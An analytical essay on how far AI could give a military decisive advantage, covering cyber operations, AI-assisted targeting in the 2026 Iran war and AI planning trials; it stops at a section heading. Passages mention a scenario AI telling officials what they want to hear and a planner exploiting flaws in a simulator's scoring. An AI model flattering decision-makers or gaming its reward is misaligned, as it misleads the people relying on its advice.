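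An attacker who breaks into a military's systems while it has better AI models may keep that access after the defender catches up. But attackers lose access over time as engineers replace computers, change passwords and install updates, usually without knowing that they are removing an intruder. To keep access to hundreds of military systems until a war starts, the attacker has to return repeatedly, risking detection each time.

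### Speed, intensity and control

In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at ETH Zürich, developed a general theory of why cyber operations had fallen short of expectations for three decades. He argues that hacking is less like bombing than like subversion, in which spies infiltrate an institution and turn it against its owners. While a bomber brings its own explosives, a hacker has to secretly exploit weaknesses in the opponent's systems. This is cheap and hard to trace, but it limits what the operation can do in three ways.

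Speed is how quickly an operation takes effect after it starts. Intensity combines the severity of the damage to each target with the number of targets. Control is the attacker's hold over both the target system and the consequences. Maschmeyer argues that a gain in one tends to reduce the other two. A hurried attacker has less time to learn the system, so the attack does less damage or the wrong damage. An attacker who wants to hit many targets at once has to use something general that spreads, and it may spread too far.

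He tests the theory on five disruptive operations in the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, using interviews in Ukraine, leaked Russian documents and forensic reports. He chose this conflict because a leading cyber power had years to work against a much weaker neighbour, which should have suited cyber operations. In December 2015, after many months of preparation, hackers cut the electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours. In 2017 the NotPetya malware did far more damage, but it spread beyond Ukraine, cost companies around the world an estimated $10 billion and hit Russian firms as well.

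Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer’s “Subversion Trilemma”*, objects that the theory leaves out several key factors and so underestimates what cyber operations can do. Maschmeyer (2022), in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond*, replies that states can use cyber operations in many settings, but that the trade-off applies wherever they rely on secret exploitation. In his theory, cyber operations become less effective as a state's goals become more important and more urgent. If he is right, disarming a major power is close to the worst use for them, because few goals are more important and the attacker has to finish before its lead runs out.

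All five operations depended on human hackers, and a superhuman AI might not face the same trade-off in the same way. The trade-off between scale and control seems the least likely to hold. NotPetya spread indiscriminately because its makers could not write a separate attack for each of thousands of computers. Thousands of copies of a capable model could do that, so a large attack would no longer have to be indiscriminate. Speed should improve too, at least for reading and writing code. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that cyber conflict already moves at network speed in individual engagements but more slowly at the operational and strategic levels, where planners have to choose targets and coordinate.

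Secrecy is harder to improve. If an attacker has 100 hidden intrusions, each with a 1 percent chance of discovery in any month, the chance that all of them stay hidden for three months is about 5 percent (0.99^300). A better attacker might cut the monthly risk to 0.1 percent, which would raise that chance to 74 percent, but defenders will also have AI to search their networks, and one discovery may prompt a search everywhere else. To reduce the risk of discovery, an attacker could wait until the last days and enter everywhere at once, but it would then know less about its targets, which is the trade-off Maschmeyer describes.

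The attacker's control over the consequences also depends on how the foreign army's officers react when their screens go dark, which no outsider can predict exactly. They may wait for instructions or drive to the next headquarters, and some may assume that a nuclear attack has begun.

### Hacking at the start of a war

The best-known attempt to blind an army by hacking came on 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Attackers disabled tens of thousands of modems that connected customers, including Ukraine's armed forces, to a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. The United States, Britain and the European Union later attributed the attack to Russia.

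The attackers had access to the system, knew it well enough, and timed the attack almost perfectly, but they had less control over where the damage spread. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring, although they kept turning. The damage to equipment was severe, but the network recovered as Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems over the following weeks. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian official, at first described a huge loss of communications, but later said the military effect had been much smaller because the satellite link was a backup. Ukraine's army continued to communicate, and Russia failed to take Kyiv.

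The Viasat hack fits Maschmeyer's theory fairly well, but a better AI model would have changed little about the outcome. The hackers disabled the network as planned, but Ukrainian commanders could still give orders without it, and the Russian ground forces that were supposed to exploit the confusion then failed. To blind Ukraine properly, Russia would have had to disable the landlines, mobile networks and radios on the same morning, and then do so again as people repaired them.

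American forces may have done better in Caracas on 3 January 2026, when they seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said American expertise had turned off most of the city's lights. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the US cyber and space commands had helped open a path for the helicopters. But the operation also used more than 150 aircraft, some of which attacked air defences with ordinary weapons. Officials have reasons to praise secret capabilities after a victory, and it is unclear from their statements how much was achieved by hacking rather than by bombs and jamming.

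Caine credited the same two commands with an early role in the American strikes on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, and with disrupting Iranian communications and sensors. Iran still fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, so any blinding fell well short of disarming it, even though Iran is far weaker than China or Russia. Hacking seems to have been useful in both 2026 operations because aircraft were already there to exploit it, and this dependence on other forces limits hacking in the scenarios.

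### When more investment helps the defender

None of these cases had superhuman AI on both sides. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's model in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) offers a way of thinking about what would happen if attackers and defenders both became much more capable. In the model, the expected success of an attack, E[*S*], is a function *F*(*A*, *D*) of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*. The balance is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that would give the attacker a chosen level of success, so a higher ratio means an easier attack.

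Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that this ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go round the end, but doubling its length may close the border completely. Their real-world example is France's Maginot Line, which Germany avoided by going through Belgium. Many earlier writers had treated the ratio as fixed, so that an attacker who needed $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences would need $6 million to overcome $2 million.

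They find the same pattern for invasions and for attacks that use undiscovered software flaws. Growing investment first favours the attacker, who finds more of the places the defender has neglected, but beyond some point it favours the defender, who begins to cover everything. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling and note that AI could have the same effect as more investment by increasing the number of flaws each side can discover.

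To illustrate the pattern for software, suppose a system has 100 flaws, each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender immediately fixes every flaw it finds. On average, the attacker is left with 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws that only it knows about.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws left to the attacker, on average | Chance that at least one is left |
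|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | over 99% |
| 50% | 25 | over 99% |
| 90% | 9 | over 99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |

The number of usable flaws peaks when each side has found half of all flaws, then falls as both find more. But an attacker may need only one usable flaw, in which case the defender gains almost nothing until it finds nearly every flaw. If both sides used similar models, they would tend to find the same flaws, so the defender would benefit sooner.

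The toy model is also the best support for the scenarios' claim. If the leader's AI finds 99 percent of the flaws and the follower's finds 50 percent, about half of the flaws remain open to attack. A lead of several months could therefore leave an opponent very exposed, even if two equally advanced sides would be safe.

The usual reply to Garfinkel and Dafoe is that finding a flaw does not fix it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies their ideas to organisations with old equipment and few specialists, where human staff would face attackers using AI. In the toy model, if both sides find 99 percent of the flaws but only 90 percent of the fixes are installed, the attacker can use about 11 of every 100 flaws, compared with about one if every fix were installed.

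Publishing a fix can put users who have not installed it at greater risk. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that the Firefox browser's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker would not have needed a lead in AI, because the model was free to download and the defenders had found the flaws themselves.

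Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, believes the difference between attackers and defenders is partly institutional. In Martin's September report, he warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. A company that lets an AI agent change its own network may break its payroll system, whereas an attacker can let an agent experiment on somebody else's network.

The figures from 2026 support both sides. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in its core in one month. This looks like the beginning of the defender's phase. Yet three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted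 attacks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses these attackers used was new; the organisations they hit could have fixed them earlier.

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, adds that defenders might not be able to afford the best AI for all their systems, whereas an attacker can concentrate on one part. That seemed a larger problem in 2025 than it does now, because a run like those on Zero Energy costs $168. At that price, a defence ministry could afford to have a model attack all its networks every week, though repairing the flaws it found would cost far more than finding them.

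Armed forces probably repair software more slowly than most companies. A navy cannot update a destroyer's combat system during a patrol, and engineers have to check that a change to a missile's software has not affected its flight. A military is exposed for as long as its AI trails the attacker's, plus the time it needs to install repairs. With a six-month lag and a year for repairs, that is eighteen months. On the dates the scenarios give, an AI that could prepare an attack in three or four months would have time to strike during that period, most plausibly to blind part of an air-defence network on the night of an air raid.

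A worried defender can disconnect equipment, keep spare radios and practise working without computers before the repairs are made. RAND expects AI to make this kind of resilience more valuable. A nuclear state can also give more of its commanders permission to fire if they lose contact with the capital. That would deter a blinding attack, but it would also make an ordinary communications failure much more dangerous.

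## Intelligence analysis and target selection

A state that cannot disarm an opponent by hacking might still find and bomb the opponent's weapons. Scenario writers expect AI to start helping with the search early. It would read the whole backlog of American intelligence that Kokotajlo and colleagues describe, and do so faster and better than human analysts can.

In *Governing Automated Strategic Intelligence*, Kruus, Thakur and colleagues (2025) expect military intelligence to be among the first areas where the best models give a country a geopolitical advantage. They imagine "CIA analysts in a data-center" who combine satellite images, phone locations, social media and documents in a single system that officials can query. OpenAI's *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* suggests that states integrating AI into intelligence analysis, planning, logistics and research could gain a decisive advantage.

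A good enough model might also work out information that nobody has collected. Pruet and colleagues distinguish social secrets, such as what a cabinet said about a war plan, from technological secrets, which are facts about the physical world. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before other researchers independently discovered and published it. A model could plausibly rediscover a weapons designer's trick without stealing it, because physics is the same for everyone. But a missile launcher's position tonight may depend on which road its crew happened to take, so finding it still requires surveillance.

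### From a sensor to a strike

The table follows one mobile launcher through the process. American agencies call the sorting and analysis in the middle "processing, exploitation, and dissemination". According to *Ontology and Cognitive Outcomes* (2020), the gap between the data they collect and the data they use has widened.

| Step | What happens | Is it software? |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A satellite, drone or radio receiver records the launcher | No; a sensor has to be in the right place at the right time |
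| Sorting | The system discards useless images, translates messages and sends the rest to the right people | Yes |
| Detection | A model marks the objects that look like launchers | Yes |
| Fusion | The system compares the image with radar, intercepts and older images | Yes, once technicians have connected the sources |
| Assessment | An analyst judges what the object is, who owns it and whether it works | Yes, but the answer can be no better than the evidence |
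| Nomination | Staff propose the target and a weapon, and an officer approves them | Partly; software can prepare the file, but the officer has the authority |
| Strike | An aircraft or missile attacks | No |
| Damage assessment | A sensor looks again, and an analyst judges whether the weapon worked | Partly; it needs a new image |

Software can do nearly all of the work between collecting intelligence and striking a target, but very little of the collection or the strike itself. A superhuman AI analyst would still depend on satellites and missiles that others control.

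### The Maven Smart System

The American military already has software for most of the middle steps. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives the fullest public account of this software. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, starting with analysis of drone footage. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner.

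The Maven Smart System, the program that officers see, puts many sources of information on one map. In 2024 Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was feeding it 179 sources. Computer-vision models put a yellow box around each possible target. A user selects one, compares nearby aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

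Much of the gain comes from connecting these systems, which does not require superhuman intelligence. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that his people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, they would have about 33 times as long for analysis.

Maven later added language models, and has included Anthropic's Claude since late 2024, according to the Arms Control Association article *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Officers can ask for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, ranked by importance. After a strike, the system can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder, citing reports in The Guardian, adds that Maven bases its weapon recommendations partly on stockpiles and past results, and uses automated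 reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

Adoption of AI for intelligence is well ahead of *AI 2027*, which places full-scale use in 2028. By February 2026, American officers were selecting targets in a major war with a leading company's model. This was possible only because the Pentagon had spent more than eight years building and connecting the system around the model. The Pentagon could now deploy a better model much faster than it deployed the first, though replacing a supplier on classified networks still takes considerable work.

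The best public measure of Maven's productivity comes from exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. About 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. However, the exercises had no real enemy trying to jam the radios or hide from the drones, and computers and communications had also improved in other ways in the twenty years since the invasion.

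An anonymous official quoted by CSIS said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster. Together, these gains would make it 50 times faster. If choosing a target once took ten hours, it would now take 12 minutes. If a missile then needs an hour to arrive, the whole process would take 72 minutes, and a superhuman model that chose instantly would save only 12 of them. Such a model could still choose better targets, or many more of them, but most of the available gain in speed has already come from AI well short of superhuman.

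### What AI contributed in Iran

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces, who called their part Operation Epic Fury, hit about 900 targets in the first 12 hours, according to Vision of Humanity, a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, and more than 1,000 in the first 24. Klare reports that on 8 April the White House put the total for the first 38 days at more than 13,000, including over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones.

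These totals measure what aircraft, missiles and software achieved together. Al-Monitor (2026) assumes that Maven played a central role in the pace of the strikes, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance. According to The Decoder, the Washington Post reported that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, with precise coordinates and an order of priority. That is a substantial contribution, but the forces struck more than a thousand targets on the first day. American planners had studied Iran's bases and nuclear sites for decades and could have listed many of them without AI.

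CSIS describes the first day's total as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which is hard to reconcile with earlier wars. In about a month of fighting in Iraq in 2003, the American-led coalition used nearly 20,000 guided bombs and missiles, or roughly 650 a day. The two counts are not directly comparable, because planners often assign several weapons to one target. Still, a force with enough aircraft could clearly hit many targets before it had machine learning, although it needed far more people to choose them.

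The pace after the first day also suggests that target selection was not the main constraint. If 1,000 of the 13,000 targets were hit on the first day, the average for the other 37 days was about 320. CSIS counted between 300 and 500 a day after three weeks, according to Al-Monitor. A system that can produce a new list in minutes could presumably have kept suggesting a thousand targets a day. The decline more likely came from limits on aircraft and weapons, a shortage of targets worth hitting, and the loss of surprise.

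AI's contribution is easier to see in tasks other than bombing, such as warning pilots of threats. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, credited AI with cutting the time to get a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery half an hour late may already have flown over it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, claimed more broadly that AI had turned processes lasting hours or days into ones lasting seconds. Both men were praising their own commands' equipment in wartime, but Conley's claim could be checked because it concerns a specific task.

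### 500 launchers among 100,000 objects

Speed helps little if the targets are wrong, and when real targets are rare, even an accurate model can be wrong about most of the objects it flags. Suppose satellites photograph 100,000 objects about the size of a missile launcher, of which 500 are launchers. A model that detects 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other objects will flag 475 launchers (0.95 × 500) and 995 other objects (0.01 × 99,500). Only about 32 percent of its 1,470 flags are correct, although it classifies nearly 99 percent of all the objects correctly.

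The result is still very useful because the model has reduced the search from 100,000 objects to 1,470, but someone has to review those. In Gaza, according to Vision of Humanity, Israeli analysts reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each recommendation from the Lavender system. At that rate, one person could review all 1,470 objects in about eight hours. At ten minutes per object, it would take about 30 people an eight-hour shift.

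Adding a second sensor is one of several changes that could improve the list. In the table, this might be a radio receiver that picks up 90 percent of the launchers and 5 percent of the other objects, independently of the camera. Staff would then keep only the objects that both sensors flagged.

| Change | Real launchers flagged | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 475 | 995 | 32% |
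| The model detects 99% of launchers | 495 | 995 | 33% |
| The model's false alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 475 | about 100 | 83% |
| The false alarm rate is 0.1%, but the enemy adds 500 perfect decoys | 475 | about 575 | 45% |
| The original model with a second sensor | about 428 | about 50 | 90% |
| A perfect model, with 200 launchers hidden in tunnels | 300 | 0 | 100% |

A better model helps most by reducing false alarms. Detecting a few more launchers hardly changes the share of flags that are correct, but a tenfold cut in false alarms raises it from a third to five-sixths. A force that fired one missile at every flag would use about three for each real launcher with the original model and 1.2 with the improved one, so better analysis can partly make up for a small stock of missiles.

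No model, however intelligent, can see into the tunnels in the last row. It could learn where the entrances are and predict when a launcher might come out, which would help a commander decide where to send a drone, but the drone would still have to go and look. The decoys are a similar problem. If a real launcher and a copy look the same on camera, a model that relies on the camera can't tell them apart. A heat sensor might distinguish them if the real one has a warm engine.

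Finding 475 of 500 launchers would be an extraordinary success in a conventional war, but missing the other 25 would be unacceptable in an attempt to disarm a nuclear state. For that purpose, the launchers a model misses matter more than its false alarms.

### When the detection is right and the target is wrong

On the first day of the war, an American cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Klare puts the death toll at more than 170, while O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, puts it at 156, including 120 children. The school had once been part of a military base. A preliminary Central Command assessment found that American intelligence maps did not record its conversion to civilian use, and that the site had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

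Accounts differ on how much AI contributed to this. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". O'Connor cites reports of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and an over-reliance on AI. By late November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its investigation.

A lower false alarm rate might not have saved the school. The building was where the map placed it, but the assessment was wrong because it relied on old information. Larry Lewis, who used to advise the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that copies existing military procedures can speed up such errors. He also warned that a force that does not assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations cannot know whether its tools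 are making things better or worse.

An earlier case in Syria separates detection from assessment even more clearly. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat said the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home. Two died, and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the people who judged it hostile were wrong.

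Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians. The number of strikes that used Maven is still classified, so the Somali record cannot show that the software caused additional deaths either. The record does give reason to doubt that better detection automatically makes strikes more accurate.

A more capable model could help prevent such errors if commanders asked it to. It could check every site on a target list against recent images and public records for signs that the site's use had changed, such as a playground. This would take it seconds, whereas an officer with a thousand targets to review has no time to do it. Lewis says militaries rarely request features for preventing civilian harm, so they do not get them.

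### Gaps, decoys and depleted stocks

*The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that the questions worth an analyst's time are those where the evidence is incomplete, ambiguous and contradictory. It quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden: "If it were a fact, it wouldn't be intelligence." On this view, the answer may not be in the archive even if AI can read all of it, and AI will be most impressive on questions that good sources already answer.

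That article is more than two years old, and current models reason much better than those available when it was written. A better reasoner can extract more from contradictory fragments of intelligence. It might notice that a supposedly abandoned depot still receives fuel, or that two informants are repeating the same rumour. It cannot recover information that nobody collected, such as an unrecorded conversation, but it should be better at recognising when the evidence is too thin to support any conclusion. That could be more valuable to a commander than another list of targets.

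Opponents will also try to corrupt the evidence. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles*, an Australian defence paper from 2021, sums up the military value of AI as "find and fool". It argues that machine learning is better and much faster than people at finding objects against a cluttered background, but easy to deceive. Pruet and colleagues list the quality of AI's analysis under deception and time pressure among the uncertainties that most need research. Iran says it has already exploited this weakness. *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, claims that footage of American strikes from July shows attacks on decoys, abandoned boats and empty crates. Press TV has a motive to claim this, but cheap decoys are a natural response to an enemy who can strike 300 targets a day.

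Each strike also uses up a weapon. By late July the Pentagon was worried about its stocks of Tomahawk and JASSM cruise missiles and of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. Ynet's *US faces 4-year missile rebuild as Iran nuclear sites remain possible targets* (2026) reports that replacing them could take four years. Software that multiplies the number of targets depletes these stocks sooner unless officers become more selective. *AI 2027* goes from the first Pentagon contracts to robot armies in less than four years.

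Supporters of the scenarios can reply that intelligence agencies still have a great deal of data they haven't examined. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan sometimes filmed around the clock without anybody watching the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. At that rate, Maxar would have needed about 31,000 analysts to keep up, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does.

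The reply is strong when the target has habits. A crew that has moved its launcher every week for three years may have left a pattern across thousands of images that no person has compared. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official interviewed by Pruet and colleagues, worries that American forces could be exposed in the same way, because "we have patterns in the way we do operations". Analyzing the archives also requires no new satellites or missiles, so a capable model could produce results within weeks of getting access.

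Old images are less useful once the target's owner changes its behaviour, as Iran's commanders had good reason to do after the first day of strikes. Archived images should therefore be most valuable at the start of a war, when they can help an attacker hit weapons in their usual places. A government that expects its rival to acquire a superhuman analyst can prepare without AI of its own by moving its forces at random, though this uses some fuel and adds wear to equipment.

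### Whether Iran's options changed

*Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (Sullivan, 2026) lists President Trump's objectives at the start of the war, which ranged from destroying Iran's ballistic missile capabilities to ensuring that it could never have a nuclear weapon. Cooper maintains that American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Israeli missiles killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and by mid-June the two sides had a preliminary peace deal. An observer could have argued then that faster targeting had contributed to a strategic effect.

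The deal did not hold, and in mid-July the United States was bombing Iran at its heaviest rate since the start of the war (McIntyre, 2026, *US is bombing Iran at the heaviest rate*). This time the fighting centred on the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil travels. After about two weeks, Cooper advised a halt because his forces had hit most of the available targets. Ynet's *CENTCOM chief urged halt to Hormuz strikes as targets ran out* (2026), relaying the American outlet Axios, adds that Omani-led diplomacy and a shortage of interceptors also influenced Trump's decision to stop. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı (2026), which relayed the same report, Cooper said the strikes had significantly weakened Iran's ability to attack ships, but that continuing them without going to full-scale war would serve no strategic purpose.

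In late November, O'Connor found that the strait was effectively under blockade and that Iran was still striking American forces in the region and the few tankers that attempted the passage. Khamenei's son had succeeded him. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said the targeting systems were generating as many valuable targets as possible but did not assess whether more strikes would win the war.

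AI-assisted targeting had at most a temporary strategic effect in Iran, if strategic effect is measured by what an opponent dares to do. It would be unfair to blame the software, which the former officials O'Connor interviewed thought had largely worked as intended. Nobody knows how the war would have gone without it, and American forces might have lost more aircraft or needed thousands more staff. But the United States could not make the strait safe for tankers, even with overwhelming air superiority and the best targeting software in the world.

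A scenario writer could object that Maven in 2026 is nothing like a superhuman analyst. Iran was still firing in November, so it evidently had weapons that American forces had not found or could not destroy without unacceptable losses or expense. The targets Cooper ran out of in July were only the known ones, and a superhuman analyst might have found more if some sensor had recorded them.

China would be much harder to search than Iran. It could shoot down drones, jam radar and attack the satellites that supply the images. Iran did none of these on a scale that stopped the campaign. China would also have more reason to attack the satellites first as AI gets better at reading their images.

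## War planning and advice to commanders

A superhuman planner would help a country get more out of the ships, aircraft and troops it already has, whereas a superhuman analyst can only work with what sensors have recorded. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) expects this benefit from its fictional AI system Agent-5, which is "by far the best strategist the US has" in every wargame and simulation.

In the slowdown ending, 400,000 copies of Safer-3 think at 75 times human speed by February 2028. They keep reports ready on the 100 questions they expect officials to ask. When officials want a plan for dealing with China, Safer-3 sets out three strategies: hold back, race or make a deal.

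In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain's staff start relying on Agent-3's advice in mid-2027 because it has built up a good record on short-term decisions. It helps less with decisions whose effects are hard to evaluate, partly because it tends to tell people what they want to hear. War plans are an extreme case, since a general may never carry out a major one and nobody finds out how the rejected options would have gone. Without that record, planners have to judge the AI by its results in wargames, so the claim that its war planning is superhuman depends on how much a wargame win proves about real war.

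### From an order to a decision

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes four steps in military planning. Suppose a brigade is ordered to open a road by Friday. Its staff begins with mission analysis, working out what the order requires and forbids, what resources the brigade has, and what is still unknown. The staff then develops several courses of action, each a complete option, such as attacking along the road or going around through the hills. Next, the staff wargames each option, with some officers playing the enemy and responding to it while others record the likely losses and delays. Finally, the commander chooses a course of action.

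A model could help at any of these steps by reading the order, generating options, playing the enemy or recommending a choice. Park and colleagues, two of whom work for South Korea's defence ministry and its research agency, note that public evaluations of complete systems are scarce because the work is secret. The public evidence comes mostly from tests of single steps.

### Understanding the problem

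The most careful test of mission analysis is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026), which gave 20 models ten fictional crises set in real places. Each crisis came with ten to twelve documents that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. In one, American forces are protecting Cuban civilians while planners have orders to prepare for regime change. A good brief keeps the two missions separate, because mixing them would support the accusation that the protection is a pretext for invasion.

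Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten briefs. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of them. Across the models, the pass rate was 58 percent when one document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several facts, and 33 percent when it had to infer a judgement that no document stated. Models were good at listing constraints but much worse at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding (31 percent) and when the decisions would have to be made (38 percent).

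About 60 percent of the failures were omissions. A commander can check a false statement but may not notice that a consideration is missing. Models also made three to five harmful mistakes per brief, such as treating a moderately confident judgement about who was responsible as a confirmed fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest but ranked fifth for coverage. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter cut off every brief in one crisis and four out of five in another.

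Another model, GPT-5.6, graded the briefs against the experts' requirements without seeing the documents. Four qualified planners graded a sample, and the model agreed with their majority view somewhat more than they agreed with one another, which makes the grading fairly credible. But no human staff wrote briefs for comparison, and a tired staff with a 3,000-word limit might have scored below 62 percent. The method would also undervalue a superhuman planner, because insights the experts had not thought of would earn no marks.

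### The Air Force's trials

The US Air Force has concentrated on the next step, producing options. Since the summer of 2025 it has run experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Software teams write a program for one small part of battle management, often in a week or two, and the Air Force compares its output with the work of military staff. In the first trial, the programs made the work about seven times faster and made roughly as many errors as people did, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

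In the second, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. The US Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* rates their accuracy as equal to humans'. One program's recommendations were valid about 70 percent of the time, and a single correction would have raised that to more than 90 percent. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. If 30 percent of 300 options have hidden flaws, finding the 90 bad plans could easily take longer than writing one good plan by hand.

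The third trial, held in September 2025, produced the most striking result. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the official account, six companies and one Air Force team brought programs, and American, Canadian and British personnel took part. The best program produced options in under a minute, and 97 percent of them were "viable and tactically valid". People took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options passed. If each human option took 19 minutes, the staff needed about 40 minutes for each usable one, compared with about one minute for the program.

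The test conditions favoured the AI over the human planners, for reasons Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the participants' normal training, such as protecting a drifting navy ship, and put them under time pressure. One participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, much of which the humans forgot or misremembered. The company behind the best program had reworked every spreadsheet beforehand so that its software could read them. Ohlund also said that none of the programs was ready for operational use, and that generating options is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can execute.

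The Air Force both organised the experiment and evaluated the options. Its percentages measure only whether an option was workable, not whether it would have beaten an enemy or was better than the other workable options. Still, people do forget a missile's range under pressure, and software far below superhuman level already removes that weakness.

The 2026 trials have moved toward joining the steps. In May, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, programs from different companies identified objects, matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and proposed courses of action. One officer said his team could now finish five or six taskings in the time one had taken a week earlier, though a week of practice probably helped too. In a further trial, which Edwards (2026) describes in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, a Space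 Force officer led a mixed crew. The trial's organisers want to move successful programs to classified networks.

Militaries could adopt planning software before the end of 2027, when military leaders in *AI 2027* begin consulting Agent-5. But War on the Rocks reports that the Pentagon missed its own July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which include software agents for battle management.

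### Rehearsing against an enemy

A workable plan can still fail against an opponent. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a prototype from the Army Cyber Institute at West Point that would let a small-unit leader rehearse a plan or ask for a better one. In Corbett's test, a simulated squad of about ten soldiers attacks another of the same size in a digital copy of a training village at Fort Irwin, California.

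The AI begins by moving at random and learns from a points system. It gains 5 points for destroying the enemy squad, 0.45 for each enemy killed and 0.002 for each decision that brings it closer to the enemy. It loses 0.5 for each of its own soldiers killed. Corbett gave it six hours on a $4,000 to $5,000 computer, because small units often have only hours to plan.

He trained five versions. All finished in time, but none met the standard for success. Four killed nobody, including the one with the highest average score, 8.66. The only version that killed anyone averaged 2.04.

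Corbett thinks the AI settled too early on mediocre routes. The points system may also have rewarded the wrong behavior. An attempt can last 5,000 steps, so if each step is one decision, a squad could in principle earn 10 points just by approaching, more than the 9.5 it would earn for wiping out ten enemies.

This is poor evidence about what superhuman AI could do, because Corbett was training a small program from scratch on a desktop computer. He now plans to start from the human leader's own plan instead. But the mismatch between score and success would be more dangerous in a stronger planner, which would be better at finding whatever the simulator rewards. For example, soldiers in this simulator cannot take cover inside buildings, so a superhuman planner could find an attack that works perfectly in the simulator but could fail against defenders shooting from windows.

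*IFPV* (2026) describes a system that tests plans against a simulated opponent. The opponent responds to a plan in real time, and the simulation accounts for weapon range and the chance of a hit. This should expose plans that would fail once an enemy reacts, provided that the simulated opponent behaves like the real one.

### Advice in a simulated crisis

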